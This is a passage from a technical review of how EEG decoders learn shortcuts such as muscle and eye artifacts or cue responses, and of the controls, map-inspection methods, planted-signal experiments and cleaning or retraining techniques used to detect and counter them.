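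According to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), several systems still depend on teacher forcing in their evaluation. Any paper that reports a score obtained with teacher forcing should also report the same system's score on noise, a control that takes little effort to run.

A related control gives a classifier only information about the stimuli or labels. Madishetty (2026), in *CIPHER*, used it in a study of 24 people who heard speech sounds, in some conditions while magnetic pulses stimulated the brain areas that control the lips or tongue. One EEG decoder distinguished consonants like s from consonants like t with 100% accuracy. A classifier that received a description of each sound and no EEG also scored 100%, on this task and all the others tested this way. This does not by itself discredit the decoder, because a description of a sound reveals which sound it is.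 But it shows that anything in the recording that follows the sound's acoustics could reveal the label, even if it involves no processing of speech as such. This includes the ear's and brain's response to a hiss or a burst.

The pulses were a second confound because the brain area they targeted was partly correlated with the type of sound. Madishetty therefore ran simpler decoders on trials without pulses and tested them on people left out of training. Depending on the EEG features, the decoders identified the consonant group with 63.3% or 70.8% accuracy and one of 11 speech sounds with 10.4% or 12.9% accuracy. Chance for the speech sounds was 9.1%, which is within the confidence interval around the 10.4%.

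In another control, Madishetty shuffled the labels within each block of pulses, which keeps any link between block and label but breaks the link between sound and label. Accuracy for the consonant groups was 82.2% with the true labels and 80.6% with the shuffled ones, and no task showed a significant difference (p ≥ 0.529). This counts against the paper's interpretation that block structure did not produce the results. The shuffled labels worked about as well as the true ones, so the accuracy above chance could come from the blocks or from unequal class sizes, and the test gives no evidence that the decoder identified sounds.

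*CIPHER* rests its main claim on a harder task, identifying the sounds in consonant–vowel–consonant words. The best error rate was 67.1%, compared with 90.9% for random guessing among 11 sounds. But someone who knew only the pattern of the words could guess each consonant from six options and each vowel from five, and would be wrong about 82% of the time. Knowing which words were in the experiment would lower the error further. A fair baseline would include that knowledge, and the decoder's advantage over it would be smaller than the paper's comparison suggests.

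### What a re-analysis can establish

When Li and colleagues showed pictures in random order, with 50 pictures per class, accuracy was at chance. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020), Ahmed, Wilbur and other members of the same group recorded one person during 1,000 presentations for each of the 40 classes, 20 times as many as before. Accuracy was slightly but significantly above chance. The smaller experiment had evidently missed a weak signal, so its chance-level accuracy did not prove that EEG contains no information about a picture's class.

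A re-analysis can therefore remove the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. Because gaze alone gives 85.6%, a score of 94% is not good evidence that a decoder recognises handwriting movements. The original decoder may still have used some brain activity, either to gain the remaining 8 points or alongside eye movements in trials where both led to the same answer.

The design of the original experiment also limits what a re-analysis can show. Researchers could hold out videos in the emotion datasets because each emotion had several, and they could test the second L because the phrase contained two. In the 40-class picture dataset, each person saw each class in a single block, so no split of one person's data can separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of recording time. Only new recordings can show how much of the filtered score came from the pictures.

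## Inspection of trained decoders: weights, maps and components

Researchers can also examine the trained decoder itself to find out which signals it uses. A decoder that relies on electrodes at the temples or forehead, where muscle activity is strongest, is probably detecting muscle activity, while one that relies on electrodes over the sensorimotor cortex is more likely to be detecting brain activity. *EEGNet* (2016), the paper on the compact network used in several studies above, recommends such checks to confirm that performance comes from relevant features rather than noise or artifacts.

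In a logistic regression, a large weight on a channel doesn't mean that the channel contains the signal the decoder detects.

### Why raw weights mislead

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem with two channels. One records a signal of interest s plus noise n, and the other records only the noise:

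x₁ = s + n,  x₂ = n.

The best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, which leaves exactly the signal s. Its weights are (1, −1), so the second channel, which contains no signal, gets a weight equal in magnitude to that of the first.

Suppose a decoder uses two electrodes, one over the sensorimotor cortex and one at the temple. The first records a brain rhythm, and muscle activity reaches both equally. The best weights for decoding the rhythm are equal and opposite, because they cancel the muscle activity. A map of the weights would still suggest a muscle shortcut, because it shows a large weight at the temple. Now suppose the decoder uses jaw tension recorded only at the temple, and a background brain rhythm reaches both electrodes equally. The best weights are again equal and opposite. Half of the total absolute weight is over the sensorimotor cortex, but the output is pure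 muscle activity.

A channel almost uncorrelated with the label can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the second has a correlation of 0.04. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation between its output and the label to 0.92.

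Their remedy is to convert the weights w into an activation pattern a, which shows how strongly the decoder's output appears in each channel. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels and ŝ is the output, then

a = Σw / Var(ŝ).

A linear decoder's activation pattern is the covariance of each channel with the decoder's output, divided by the variance of that output. *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals* uses this form of the formula for magnetic recordings of the brain.

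In the two-channel example, let s and n be independent, with variances σ² and τ². The first channel then has variance σ² + τ², the second has variance τ², and their covariance is τ². Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives

Σw = (σ² + τ² − τ², τ² − τ²) = (σ², 0).

The output is s, with variance σ², so the pattern is (1, 0). It correctly assigns the signal to the first channel alone.

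Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels and compared both the raw weights and the converted patterns with the true pattern. The correlation for the raw weights was 0.44 without a penalty, and 0.65 or 0.76 with one of two common penalties. For the converted patterns it was 0.96 to 0.99. All the weight maps included a patch where there was only noise, and this patch was so stable across datasets that it would have passed a significance test. Penalties that set most weights to zero make a map tidier but don't solve the problem.

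### What an activation pattern can't show

The conversion shows where the decoder's output appears in the recording, not exactly which channels the decoder used. Haufe and colleagues warn that a pattern also highlights any other process correlated with the extracted signal. This limitation matters a great deal for shortcuts because a confound is, by definition, correlated with the label.

In the two-feature example from the theory section, the muscle feature predicts the label better than the brain feature. A decoder that uses only muscle has weights of 0 for brain and 1 for muscle, but its pattern, before scaling, is 0.25 for brain and 2 for muscle. The brain feature appears in the pattern, although the decoder ignores it, because both features vary with the label. The best combined rule has a pattern of 0.52 for brain and 2.06 for muscle, and the two patterns would be hard to tell apart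 in noisy data.

For ordinary least-squares regression, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the label, which a researcher could calculate without training a decoder. Such a pattern can reveal a confound in the data, but it is poor evidence that the model has learned a shortcut.

### Relevance maps for neural networks

A neural network has no single weight for each channel, so researchers calculate how much each input value contributed to a particular decision. *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification* (Sturm, Bach and colleagues, 2016) first applied layer-wise relevance propagation to EEG. The method works backwards from the network's output, layer by layer, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions (activity times weight). The relevances of all the inputs add up to the output.

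In one study, a small network was trained on EEG from ten people imagining movements. In trials it classified correctly and confidently, the relevance was concentrated over the sensorimotor cortex, as expected. In trials it got wrong or was unsure about, some relevance lay at the front and back of the head, which the researchers attributed to possible eye movements and visual activity. Such maps are useful for diagnosing errors, but the researchers judged them by whether they looked plausible. The network was also less accurate than a standard linear method for eight of the ten people.

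Relevance maps also have the same problem as weights. In the two-channel example, suppose s is 1 and n is 5 at some moment. The channels then record 6 and 5, and the output is 6 − 5 = 1. Layer-wise relevance propagation assigns a relevance of 6 to the first channel and −5 to the second, although the second contains no signal.

### Maps that survive a scrambled network

A map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recalculated the maps. In a second test, they compared maps from networks trained on shuffled labels with maps from networks trained on the correct labels.

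Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps regardless of how many layers were randomised. Plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes with each input value, and GradCAM passed both tests. Integrated Gradients, which is popular in EEG research, gave a mixed result. The signs of its values changed almost immediately, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by the input.

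An EEG map made this way could highlight a jaw clench simply because the voltage is large, whatever the network has learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result of the randomisation test depends on the data and the task. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless. The paper also points out that the correct map is generally unknown, so researchers need data for which they know it.

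### Tests on EEG with a known answer

Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026) simulated such data in *EEG-PRISM*. Each of their four classes had its own frequency band, and the signal came from a random place in the brain. They trained five networks, calculated relevance with up to four methods and converted the results into frequencies and brain locations. The maps showed the correct band in 94% to 100% of cases, but the correct brain region, out of five, in only 60% to 69%, where chance was 20%. The average location error was about 3 centimetres.

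This suggests that the frequencies in a map are more trustworthy than the locations. However, the simulation contained no muscle activity, and the method assigns all relevance to sources inside the brain. If a network relied on the temple muscle, the method would have to place that signal somewhere in the brain, perhaps in the cortex just beneath the muscle.

Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, used real recordings with a confound they could include or leave out. In two public datasets, with 85 and 54 usable participants, an arrow told people which hand to imagine moving. The brain's response to the arrow can reveal the label without any imagined movement. The researchers trained two networks, DeepConvNet and the much larger REVE, on windows that started either when the arrow appeared or half a second later. Starting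 when the arrow appeared raised accuracy on people left out of training by 5.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

In the first dataset, the maps clearly reflected the change. With the arrow included, DeepConvNet's relevance peaked 0.19 seconds after the arrow appeared, and two electrodes towards the back of the head, P3 and P4, accounted for 30% of the relevance. Without the arrow, relevance was spread over the whole trial and was highest at C3 and C4, over the sensorimotor cortex. Three mapping methods gave similar results. A separate analysis of the averaged EEG also found a response at about 0.2 seconds that differed between left and right arrows. In the second dataset, the maps changed in the same direction but less distinctly.

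These maps correctly identified a shortcut but were a less reliable guide to removing it. When the researchers deleted the electrodes P3, Pz and P4 and retrained DeepConvNet, including the arrow still raised accuracy from 75.1% to 84.3%, because the visual response also reaches other electrodes. REVE's maps had peaks about one second apart, which could be mistaken for a brain rhythm but probably arose because the network cuts EEG into one-second pieces.

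In the maps from the later window, relevance at C3 and C4 is good evidence against reliance on the arrow, but it doesn't rule out muscle activity. The first dataset has 27 electrodes around the sensorimotor cortex and none at the temples or on the forehead, so no map could have shown relevance there. Goncharova and colleagues found that jaw clenching also raises power at C3 and C4.

Researchers can also check a map by masking the inputs it ranks highest and measuring how far the network's confidence falls. A steep fall shows that the network used those inputs, but not whether they contained brain or muscle activity. *EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) builds this check into a tool for large EEG networks, then gives the results to a language model, which writes a report relating them to known physiology. The report could make muscle activity easier to mistake for brain activity, since it is easy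 to write a plausible explanation involving the frontal cortex for a map produced by the forehead muscle.

A reliable map also does not guarantee that a network performs well. *Beyond Reconstruction* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated nine networks that remove artifacts from EEG and found that their scores for map reliability differed markedly from their scores for cleaning the signal.

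### A speech-imagery decoder under four tests

*Unpacking the Success of Riemannian Tangent Space Decoding for Speech Imagery*, by Tates, Matran-Fernandez and colleagues, combines several of these techniques in the most thorough inspection of a decoder for imagined speech. The decoder uses a method that has done well on such data. It calculates how strongly each pair of channels varies together in each frequency band, transforms these values so that a linear model can handle them, and feeds them to a logistic regression whose penalty sets more than 95% of the weights to zero.

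They applied it to two datasets with 15 people each. One was the 2020 competition dataset that Adeika and Osuagwu also analysed, from which they took the phrases "hello" and "thank you". The other, published by Nguyen and colleagues in 2017, includes vowels, short words such as "in" and long words such as "cooperate". Median accuracies were as follows, with chance at 50%:

| Test | Competition data | Nguyen data |
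|---|---|---|
| Segments or trials split at random | 75% | 89% |
| Related segments or trials kept together | 73% | 74% |
| Half a second just after the imagery | 71% | 55% |
| Related items kept together, below 40 Hz only | 65% | 74% |

The first source of inflated accuracy is how the data were split. Following the original study, Tates and colleagues cut each trial in the Nguyen data into three 1.4-second segments that started 0.1 seconds apart. Neighbouring segments therefore share 93% of their readings, so a random split leaks data between the training and test sets. Keeping each trial's segments together lowered accuracy by 15 points.

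The competition organisers shuffled the trials before releasing them, so nobody can reconstruct which ones were recorded close together. Tates and colleagues had to guess at the groups, so the small drop from 75% to 73% is not reassuring. Their temporal sanity check is more informative, because accuracy was still 71% after the imagery had stopped, when a decoder of imagined speech should fail. They consider this definitive proof that the decoder used the time of recording, as decoders can in a block design. It is strong evidence, but participants repeated each phrase four times in a row, so some may already have been preparing the next repetition. The drop when frequencies above 40 Hz were missing would also fit muscle tone that changed slowly over the session.

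In the Nguyen data, accuracy fell to 55% after the imagery, so the decoder must have used something that happened during it, though not necessarily inner speech. Only the comparison of long with short words gave high accuracy, with a median of about 75%. For pairs of vowels or of words of similar length, average performance was below the threshold for significance. The second source of inflation is that the long and short words differed in more than their sound. A long word takes longer to imagine, and the word stayed on the screen throughout, so the two classes also differed visually.

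To find out which differences the decoder used, the researchers mapped the absolute weights for the six people in this comparison. In four of them, the weights were concentrated at the edge of the cap. The other two had more diffuse maps and the lowest accuracies. The concentration at the edge is by itself weak evidence of artifacts, because the maps show raw weights and the decoder may have used the outer electrodes to cancel noise.

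The independent components are better evidence because they show a difference between the classes. Tates and colleagues selected the components that contributed most to the heavily weighted channels in the two people with the highest accuracy. The same decoder had apparently used a different shortcut in each person. In participant 14, the components were at the front and side of the head and had more power for "cooperate" than for "in", mainly above 20 Hz. Muscle tension that builds up over a longer word would explain this. In participant 10, the components were at the back of the head and differed between the two words at around 5 to 10 Hz, which suggests the brain's response to the word on the screen.

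Finally, the researchers retrained the decoder on fewer features. With one channel and one frequency band, it reached 60.9% for participant 10 but only 46.4% for participant 14, who needed two channels to reach 62.7%. They argue that inner speech involves a wide network of brain areas, so success with so few features suggests an artifact. This is their weakest argument, because one electrode picks up activity from a broad area of cortex, and a single well-placed electrode can detect a real mu rhythm.

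### EEG-D3 and "hidden overfitting"

Researchers can also build a network whose parts are easier to inspect. In *EEG-D3*, Ludwig, Bakas and colleagues (2025) divided a network into 16 separate subnetworks, each of which reduces a 1.5-second window of EEG to one number. They trained it on four datasets of real and imagined movement to identify which part of a trial each window came from, without using the movement labels. They then examined each subnetwork's frequencies, electrodes and activity over a trial.

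One subnetwork responded to blinks, which were rare during the task and common just after it. Another responded to the cue. Two others tracked the drop in brain rhythms during movement and their rise afterwards. The researchers kept only the last two and trained a six-parameter classifier on them.

For comparison, they trained EEGNet and a newer network, EEGConformer, to tell movement from the rest period before the cue. Both did better than the six-parameter classifier on new people in the same test. They then replaced the rest periods with control trials, in which participants received the same kind of cue but kept still. The two standard networks lost 16 to 18 points, while the small classifier gained 3 points at the start of the movement and lost 2 after it.

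Ludwig and colleagues call this "hidden overfitting". In the terms used here it is a shortcut, because the networks did work on new people.

They also showed that filtering is a weak defence. After they removed all frequencies below 8 Hz, blinks were no longer visible in the traces, but a simple network with two filter layers could reconstruct most of the blinks, even in people it had not been trained on.

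The method can miss muscle activity because it separates only signals that occur at different times in at least one dataset. The researchers acknowledge that it can't separate left-hand from right-hand movements. If people tense their jaws whenever they move their hands, the same subnetwork could capture both the tension and the brain's response to the movement. The control trials wouldn't reveal this, since people who keep still have no reason to tense their jaws. The subnetwork for the drop in brain rhythms also covers a wide range of frequencies, including much of the range in which muscles are active. Its strongest weights are mostly over the sensorimotor cortex, which is encouraging, but these are raw weights, which don't reliably show where a signal comes from.

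### Choosing what to test next

A behavioural test can show that a decoder depends on something other than the intended signal, but not what that something is. The loss on control trials could have come from blinks, the response to the cue or both, and inspection gave the researchers specific candidates for the cause. Inspection can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as the word on the screen in participant 10's recordings.

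A suspicious map is not enough to reject a decoder, however. The classifier for imagined syllables in the study by Bhadra and colleagues used gamma activity from the temples, which could mean that it detected muscle tension or that it subtracted muscle noise from other channels. To test this, researchers could add muscle activity to the recordings at every electrode it would normally reach. A decoder that subtracts muscle noise should hardly change its output, while one that detects muscle tension should change its answers.

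## Intervention experiments: planted signals, cleaning and retraining

Inspecting a decoder can suggest which signals it uses. Researchers can test this by changing the recordings or the training and measuring how the decoder's accuracy changes. The most controlled test is to plant a signal in real EEG, because researchers then know the signal's size and how it relates to the label.

### Planted brain signals

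A decoder may perform at chance on imagined speech because the recordings contain no brain signal it could use, or because it fails to find a signal that is there. To distinguish these cases, Adeika and Osuagwu planted a brain signal in the inner-speech trials of "Thinking out loud". Speech should weaken the mu and beta rhythms over the sensorimotor cortex, so they reduced each participant's own 8–30 Hz activity by a fixed fraction for 1.5 seconds, at a slightly different position for each of the four words. Scaling down real activity, instead of adding an artificial wave, preserved the natural timing and spread of each recording. They also varied the effect's position between people and its size and timing between trials.

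A 10% reduction came to 0.54 microvolts at its peak. Under criteria set in advance, a decoder counted as detecting the effect only if its mean accuracy reached 30.3%, at least eight of the ten participants individually passed their threshold, and the group's accuracy was significantly above the 25% chance level.

| Planted reduction | Band power, same person | EEGNet, same person | Band power, new person | EEGNet, new person |
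|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 24.3% | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| 0.54 µV | 57.8% | 24.8% | 44.1% | 25.3% |
| 1.08 µV | 81.7% | 25.7% | 59.3% | 30.4% |
| 2.16 µV | 93.0% | 25.8% | 77.2% | 66.2% |
| 4.31 µV | 98.1% | 28.8% | 82.5% | 77.2% |

The smallest effect that met the detection criterion was 0.54 microvolts for the logistic regression on band power. EEGNet, when trained and tested on the same person, did not detect an effect even eight times that size.

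Adeika and Osuagwu trace the failure to EEGNet's design. The network filters the signal, passes it through a unit that is almost linear near zero, and averages the result over time. A wave A·sin(t) averages to zero over whole cycles for any amplitude A, so the averaging removes most of the information about the rhythm's strength. The squared wave averages to A²/2, which depends on the amplitude. Band power and ShallowConvNet, another small network, both use the square. ShallowConvNet detected the effect at 2.16 microvolts on the same data.

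The design can't be the whole explanation, because EEGNet also detected a 2.16-microvolt signal when it was tested on new people and had about 2,000 training trials instead of about 180. EEGNet can learn this kind of signal, but it needs far more data than most studies collect from one person.

A null result is hard to interpret without a detection floor. EEGNet scored 24.3% on the unaltered inner speech of people it had trained on, but it would have scored about the same if their rhythms had weakened by 2 microvolts, so its score is not evidence that the brain signal is absent. The band-power decoder's 26.6% is more informative, because its score would probably have been well above chance if the rhythms had weakened by 0.54 microvolts.

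That conclusion covers only the type of effect that the researchers planted. For a brief voltage deflection, the band-power floor was 3.39 microvolts. Neither band power nor a decoder based on how channels vary together could detect planted differences in the timing of a rhythm at any size tested. Both methods also missed nearly all planted links between theta and beta rhythms, which imagined speech may involve. Floors also differ between datasets. By a more sensitive criterion, the lowest floor for a drop in rhythm was 2.35 microvolts in KaraOne, compared with 0.27 in "Thinking out loud".

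A decoder that misses a weak brain signal can still detect a strong muscle signal. The larger version of EEGNet in the table also recognised spoken words from two lip electrodes with 74.3% accuracy. At the electrodes outside the cap, power between 20 and 45 Hz was about nine times as high during speech aloud as in the silent conditions. Lip movement probably also produces slow voltage shifts, which do not cancel out when the network averages over time. If such a network is trained on a recording that contains both signals, it will tend to become a muscle decoder, even if the brain signal is large enough for a simpler method to find.

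### Planted confounds

Researchers can also plant the confound. The best-known benchmark of this kind is Waterbirds, which consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background. Bird type and background together define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy among them.

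A model that uses only the background would score 95% on new pictures with the same mix, but its worst-group accuracy would be 0%. Its average accuracy would stay high because the exceptions are rare, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. For the headset user, the four groups would be "push" and neutral trials, each split by whether the jaw is tight or slack.

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) applies the same principle to skin photographs and chest X-rays. The researchers added artificial marks, some imitating traces of particular scanners, and varied how strongly the marks correlated with the diagnosis in the training images. In the test images, the marks were equally common in both classes, so a model that relied only on them would do no better than chance.

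An experiment with speech recordings is closer to the muscle problem because the planted signal is a sound from the body. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs only to recordings labelled "happy", at random points. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random happy recording above a random recording of another emotion, rose from 0.761 to 0.943. An ordinary test would count this as an improvement, although the model had probably learned to detect coughs.

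The equivalent EEG experiment would add recorded muscle activity to one class during training, then test the decoder with that activity in both classes, in neither, or only in the other one. The materials are already available. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *EEGdenoiseNet*, published 4,514 two-second segments of EEG and 5,598 segments of facial muscle activity, which users can mix by the formula

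y = x + λn,

where x is the EEG, n is the muscle activity and λ sets its strength. At the strongest setting in their tests, the muscle activity has about five times the amplitude of the EEG. But the dataset's purpose is to test cleaning methods, so its labels are the original EEG segments and not mental states.

*A Statistical Mixture-of-Experts Framework for EMG Artifact Removal in EEG* (2025) sorted muscle recordings into three types by how much their voltage originally varied, put them all on the same scale and added them to EEG. A network trained to classify these mixtures identified the type of muscle recording with 72% accuracy. It could not have done so by signal strength alone, so equalising the strength of muscle activity between two classes would not necessarily remove the confound.

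Planted muscle activity is also simpler than real muscle activity. Each segment in *EEGdenoiseNet* covers a single channel, so it doesn't show how muscle activity spreads over the scalp. *SSDLabeler* (2025) criticises earlier mixtures for adding only one type of artifact at a time, and adds several together, as they occur in real recordings. *Methods for motion artifact reduction in online brain-computer interface experiments*, a systematic review, warns that simulated artifacts do not cover the full range of real ones. A decoder that ignores planted muscle activity may therefore still respond to a real clench.

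### What filters, regression and ICA leave behind

The simplest way to remove muscle activity before training is to filter the signal, which discards whole frequency ranges but can't separate brain from muscle activity within the range it keeps. Filtering also spreads each moment of the signal over its neighbours. Adeika and Osuagwu calculate that a standard filter for removing drift below 1 Hz spreads it over about 3.3 seconds. The trials in their competition dataset last 3.1 seconds and are stored end to end, so filtering the whole file would mix each trial with the next one, which may belong to the test set.

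Regression uses extra electrodes on the face or neck as a reference. If e is the voltage at a scalp electrode and r is the reference, both measured from their averages, the cleaned signal is

e′ = e − βr,  β = cov(e, r) / var(r).

This removes everything in e that is proportional to the reference. It leaves activity from muscles far from the reference electrodes, and it also removes any brain activity that reaches the reference.

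ICA needs no reference, because it separates the recording into sources by assuming that each has a fixed pattern across the scalp. Blinks fit this assumption well, but movements whose pattern changes from trial to trial do not. Muscle activity is also hard to capture as one fixed pattern because even a single muscle contains many motor units in different places. This problem also limits *EEGdenoiseNet*, because Zhang and colleagues used ICA to prepare their "clean" EEG. If some muscle activity survived that step, a network trained on the dataset learns to preserve it.

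The trained networks removed artifacts better than simple filtering, but noise remained at high frequencies. Two of the networks also got worse on new muscle segments as training continued, which suggests they had memorised the training examples.

### Cleaned recordings compared with paralysis

To measure how much muscle activity a cleaning method leaves behind, researchers need to know what the EEG would have looked like without any. The Flinders group had recorded muscle-free EEG from its six volunteers while they were paralysed. Pope and colleagues cleaned the recordings made before paralysis and divided the remaining power by the power during paralysis. A ratio of 1 means the cleaned recording has as much power as one without muscle activity.

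They tested ICA and two versions of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which separates components by how closely each resembles itself a moment later. Muscle activity changes quickly, so it scores low. In the better version, a support vector machine sorted the components into brain and non-brain. They also tried each method with a Laplacian filter:

| Cleaning method | Beta band | Gamma band | With a Laplacian filter |
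|---|---|---|---|
| None | about twice the paralysed level, more at the edges | far above it | little muscle activity at the centre, much at the edges |
| Basic CCA | almost unchanged | almost unchanged | slightly better at the edges |
| ICA | close to the paralysed level at nearly all electrodes | still heavily contaminated | sometimes much better at the edges |
| CCA with a support vector machine | close to it, even at the sides | still severely contaminated | almost no muscle activity anywhere |

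Without the Laplacian filter, muscle activity became noticeable at about 20 Hz over much of the central scalp, and the two better methods raised this to about 40 Hz. Cleaning therefore helps decoders that use mu and beta rhythms much more than those that use gamma.

The last combination in the table worked best, but the group had used the same six recordings in its earlier work on these methods, so this was not an independent test. Equal power also doesn't guarantee equal content, because a method that removes some brain activity and leaves the same amount of muscle activity would have a ratio of 1. Finally, the volunteers were resting, and a method that works on resting muscle tone may fail on the contractions of someone who is speaking or trying hard to move a cube.

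Pope and colleagues advise researchers to start with at least 64 electrodes, which rules out most consumer headsets.

### Accuracy before and after cleaning

Many studies clean the data, retrain the decoder and report that accuracy hardly changed. Zhang and Luck (2025), in *Assessing the impact of artifact correction and artifact rejection on the performance*, made the broadest comparison. They used ICA to remove blinks and dealt with muscle activity by discarding trials with large voltages. ICA alone did not significantly improve accuracy in any of 15 comparisons. When they also rejected bad trials at ordinary thresholds, accuracy improved slightly in two. Kang, Chen and Wallraven (2024), in *I see artifacts*, found that removing artifacts with ICA did not improve decoding by neural networks in three brain-computer interface tasks.

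Kessler, Enge and Skeide (2025), in *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*, reached a different result with some of the same data. They tried 2,592 combinations of processing steps on seven experiments with 40 people, and every type of artifact correction tended to lower accuracy. Removing eye artifacts lowered it most when the decoder had to tell whether a target was on the left or the right, because people tend to look toward the target. For muscle artifacts, the largest drop came when the decoder had to tell left-hand from right-hand button presses.

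Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. Kessler and colleagues removed muscle components and decoded single trials. Zhang and Luck removed only blink components and decoded averages of several trials. Averaging partly cancels muscle activity unless it is synchronised with the event. Zhang and Luck state that they did not test whether cleaning removed confounds, but they still recommend correcting eye artifacts because blinks can differ between classes. In one experiment, people blinked differently on correct and incorrect responses, and accuracy fell slightly after correction and rejection.

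Unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that a decoder doesn't rely on muscle, because cleaning can remove most of the muscle power without removing much of the information. Take the muscle feature from the theory section, which alone gives 84.1% accuracy, and add background noise with a tenth of its standard deviation. Accuracy is then 84.0%. If cleaning removes 90% of the muscle power and leaves the background alone, the separation between the classes is

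√0.1 / √(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.953,

and accuracy is Φ(0.953), or 83.0%. A method that removed nine-tenths of the contamination would have cost the decoder one point. The decoder can also compensate for a larger loss by using another signal that predicts the label, since researchers usually retrain it after cleaning.

A fall in accuracy is ambiguous too, because ICA may remove brain activity along with artifacts. Any brain activity lost this way would have mattered in the button-press task, since moving the left or right hand changes activity on opposite sides of the sensorimotor cortex. Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate the effects of the two losses.

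If accuracy rises after cleaning, the artifacts had been acting partly as noise. In *Improved SSVEP Classification Through EEG Artifact Reduction Using Auxiliary Sensors*, the decoder used electrodes at the back of the head to recognise the brain's response to a flickering light. Removing artifacts by regression on extra electrodes raised accuracy on new people from 70.8% to 79.9%. The removed activity had evidently hurt accuracy more than it helped, although this doesn't prove that everything left came from the brain.

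### Training with muscle activity from other trials

Researchers can make muscle activity useless as a predictor instead of removing it. Sato and colleagues did this with the speech decoder in *Scaling Law in Neural Data*. All the recordings came from one healthy man, who read aloud on 48 days with 128 electrodes over the language areas of the left hemisphere. The decoder had to match five seconds of EEG to the right audio among 512 segments. Its ten best guesses included the right segment 76.0% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

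The researchers had used regression to subtract from the EEG whatever the electrodes at the eye and lips could predict. Even so, when they gave the trained decoder the signal from those electrodes instead of EEG, it found the right audio among its ten best guesses in 13.8% to 28.8% of cases, with the highest figure coming from the electrodes around the eye. Regression may have left muscle activity in the training data. The decoder may also have learned when the man was speaking and when he paused, a pattern that muscle signals follow too.

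They then trained the decoder on mixtures,

X = (1 − α)·EEG + α·EMG,

in which the EMG came from a different segment and α was a random value between 0 and 0.95. The decoder had to find the audio that matched the EEG and ignore the audio that matched the EMG. The figures given earlier, about 3% from EMG and 70% from EEG, came from mixtures with the upper lip's activity. With other signals in the mixture, accuracy was 3.2% to 7.0% from the eye and lip signals and 69.0% to 72.3% from EEG.

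This is good evidence that the new decoder no longer responded much to muscle activity in the form the face electrodes recorded. It also rules out the simplest shortcut, a rule that works equally well on lip EMG and scalp EEG. Sato and colleagues conclude that the decoder relied mainly on brain signals, but their test can't establish that, because the muscle activity already in the EEG still matched the audio.

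A small extension of the two-feature example shows how much this could matter. Suppose muscle activity reaches the decoder as two independent features, m₁ and m₂, each as informative as the muscle feature before. The first resembles the signal at the lips. The second reflects how activity from the jaw, tongue and neck is distributed over the scalp, which a lip electrode doesn't record. If the researchers add enough unrelated lip activity in training, the decoder learns to ignore m₁:

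| Test input | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Brain feature, m₁ and m₂ | 92.5% | 84.9% |
| m₁ alone | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| Brain feature alone | 59.9% | 59.9% |

The retrained decoder still gets nearly all its accuracy from muscle, through m₂. But the test on m₁ suggests that the problem has gone, and overall accuracy has fallen only slightly. Sato and colleagues also reported these two results.

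A stricter version would add muscle activity with a realistic distribution across all 128 electrodes, including activity from the jaw, tongue and neck. The researchers could record it while the man clenched his jaw and moved his mouth without speaking. Even that would not show whether the decoder works for people who can't speak, which Sato and colleagues did not test.

### Training for the worst group

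General methods against shortcuts mostly use the trials in which the confound and the label disagree. Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained classifiers for the worst group instead of the average. If L_g is the average loss on group g, the method chooses the weights θ that solve

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

In practice, training gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. On Waterbirds, this stops the thousands of ordinary pictures from outweighing the 56 waterbirds on land. But a large network can reduce its loss on 56 pictures by memorising them, so the method worked well only when the researchers limited overfitting, either by strongly penalising large network weights or by stopping training early.

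In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) describe a method that needs less computation. They trained a network normally, then kept its learned features and retrained only the last layer on a small set in which the groups were equally common. This brought worst-group accuracy to about the level of group-robust training. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar later found that separate groups of neurons encode the shortcut and the real feature, which helps to explain why retraining the last layer can work.

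Retraining the last layer can't work if the network never learned the real feature. In the injection experiment, EEGNet trained on one person's data showed almost no sign of having learned a brain signal of 4.31 microvolts, so retraining the last layer of such a network would probably not recover the signal.

Both methods also need to know which group each trial belongs to, and EEG datasets rarely include a label for muscle tension. Researchers could derive one from a muscle electrode or from an artifact classifier such as the one *SSDLabeler* trains. But muscle tension varies continuously, so dividing trials into "tight" and "slack" leaves variation within each group.

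In the two-feature example, suppose the researchers call every trial with m above zero "tight" and balance the data so that half the trials in each class are tight. Among the tight trials, the muscle feature still averages 1.29 for "push" and 0.53 for neutral. A linear decoder fitted by least squares to the balanced data would still give the muscle feature about 1.2 times the weight of the brain feature, down from four times originally. Finer groups would reduce the problem, but each would contain fewer trials.

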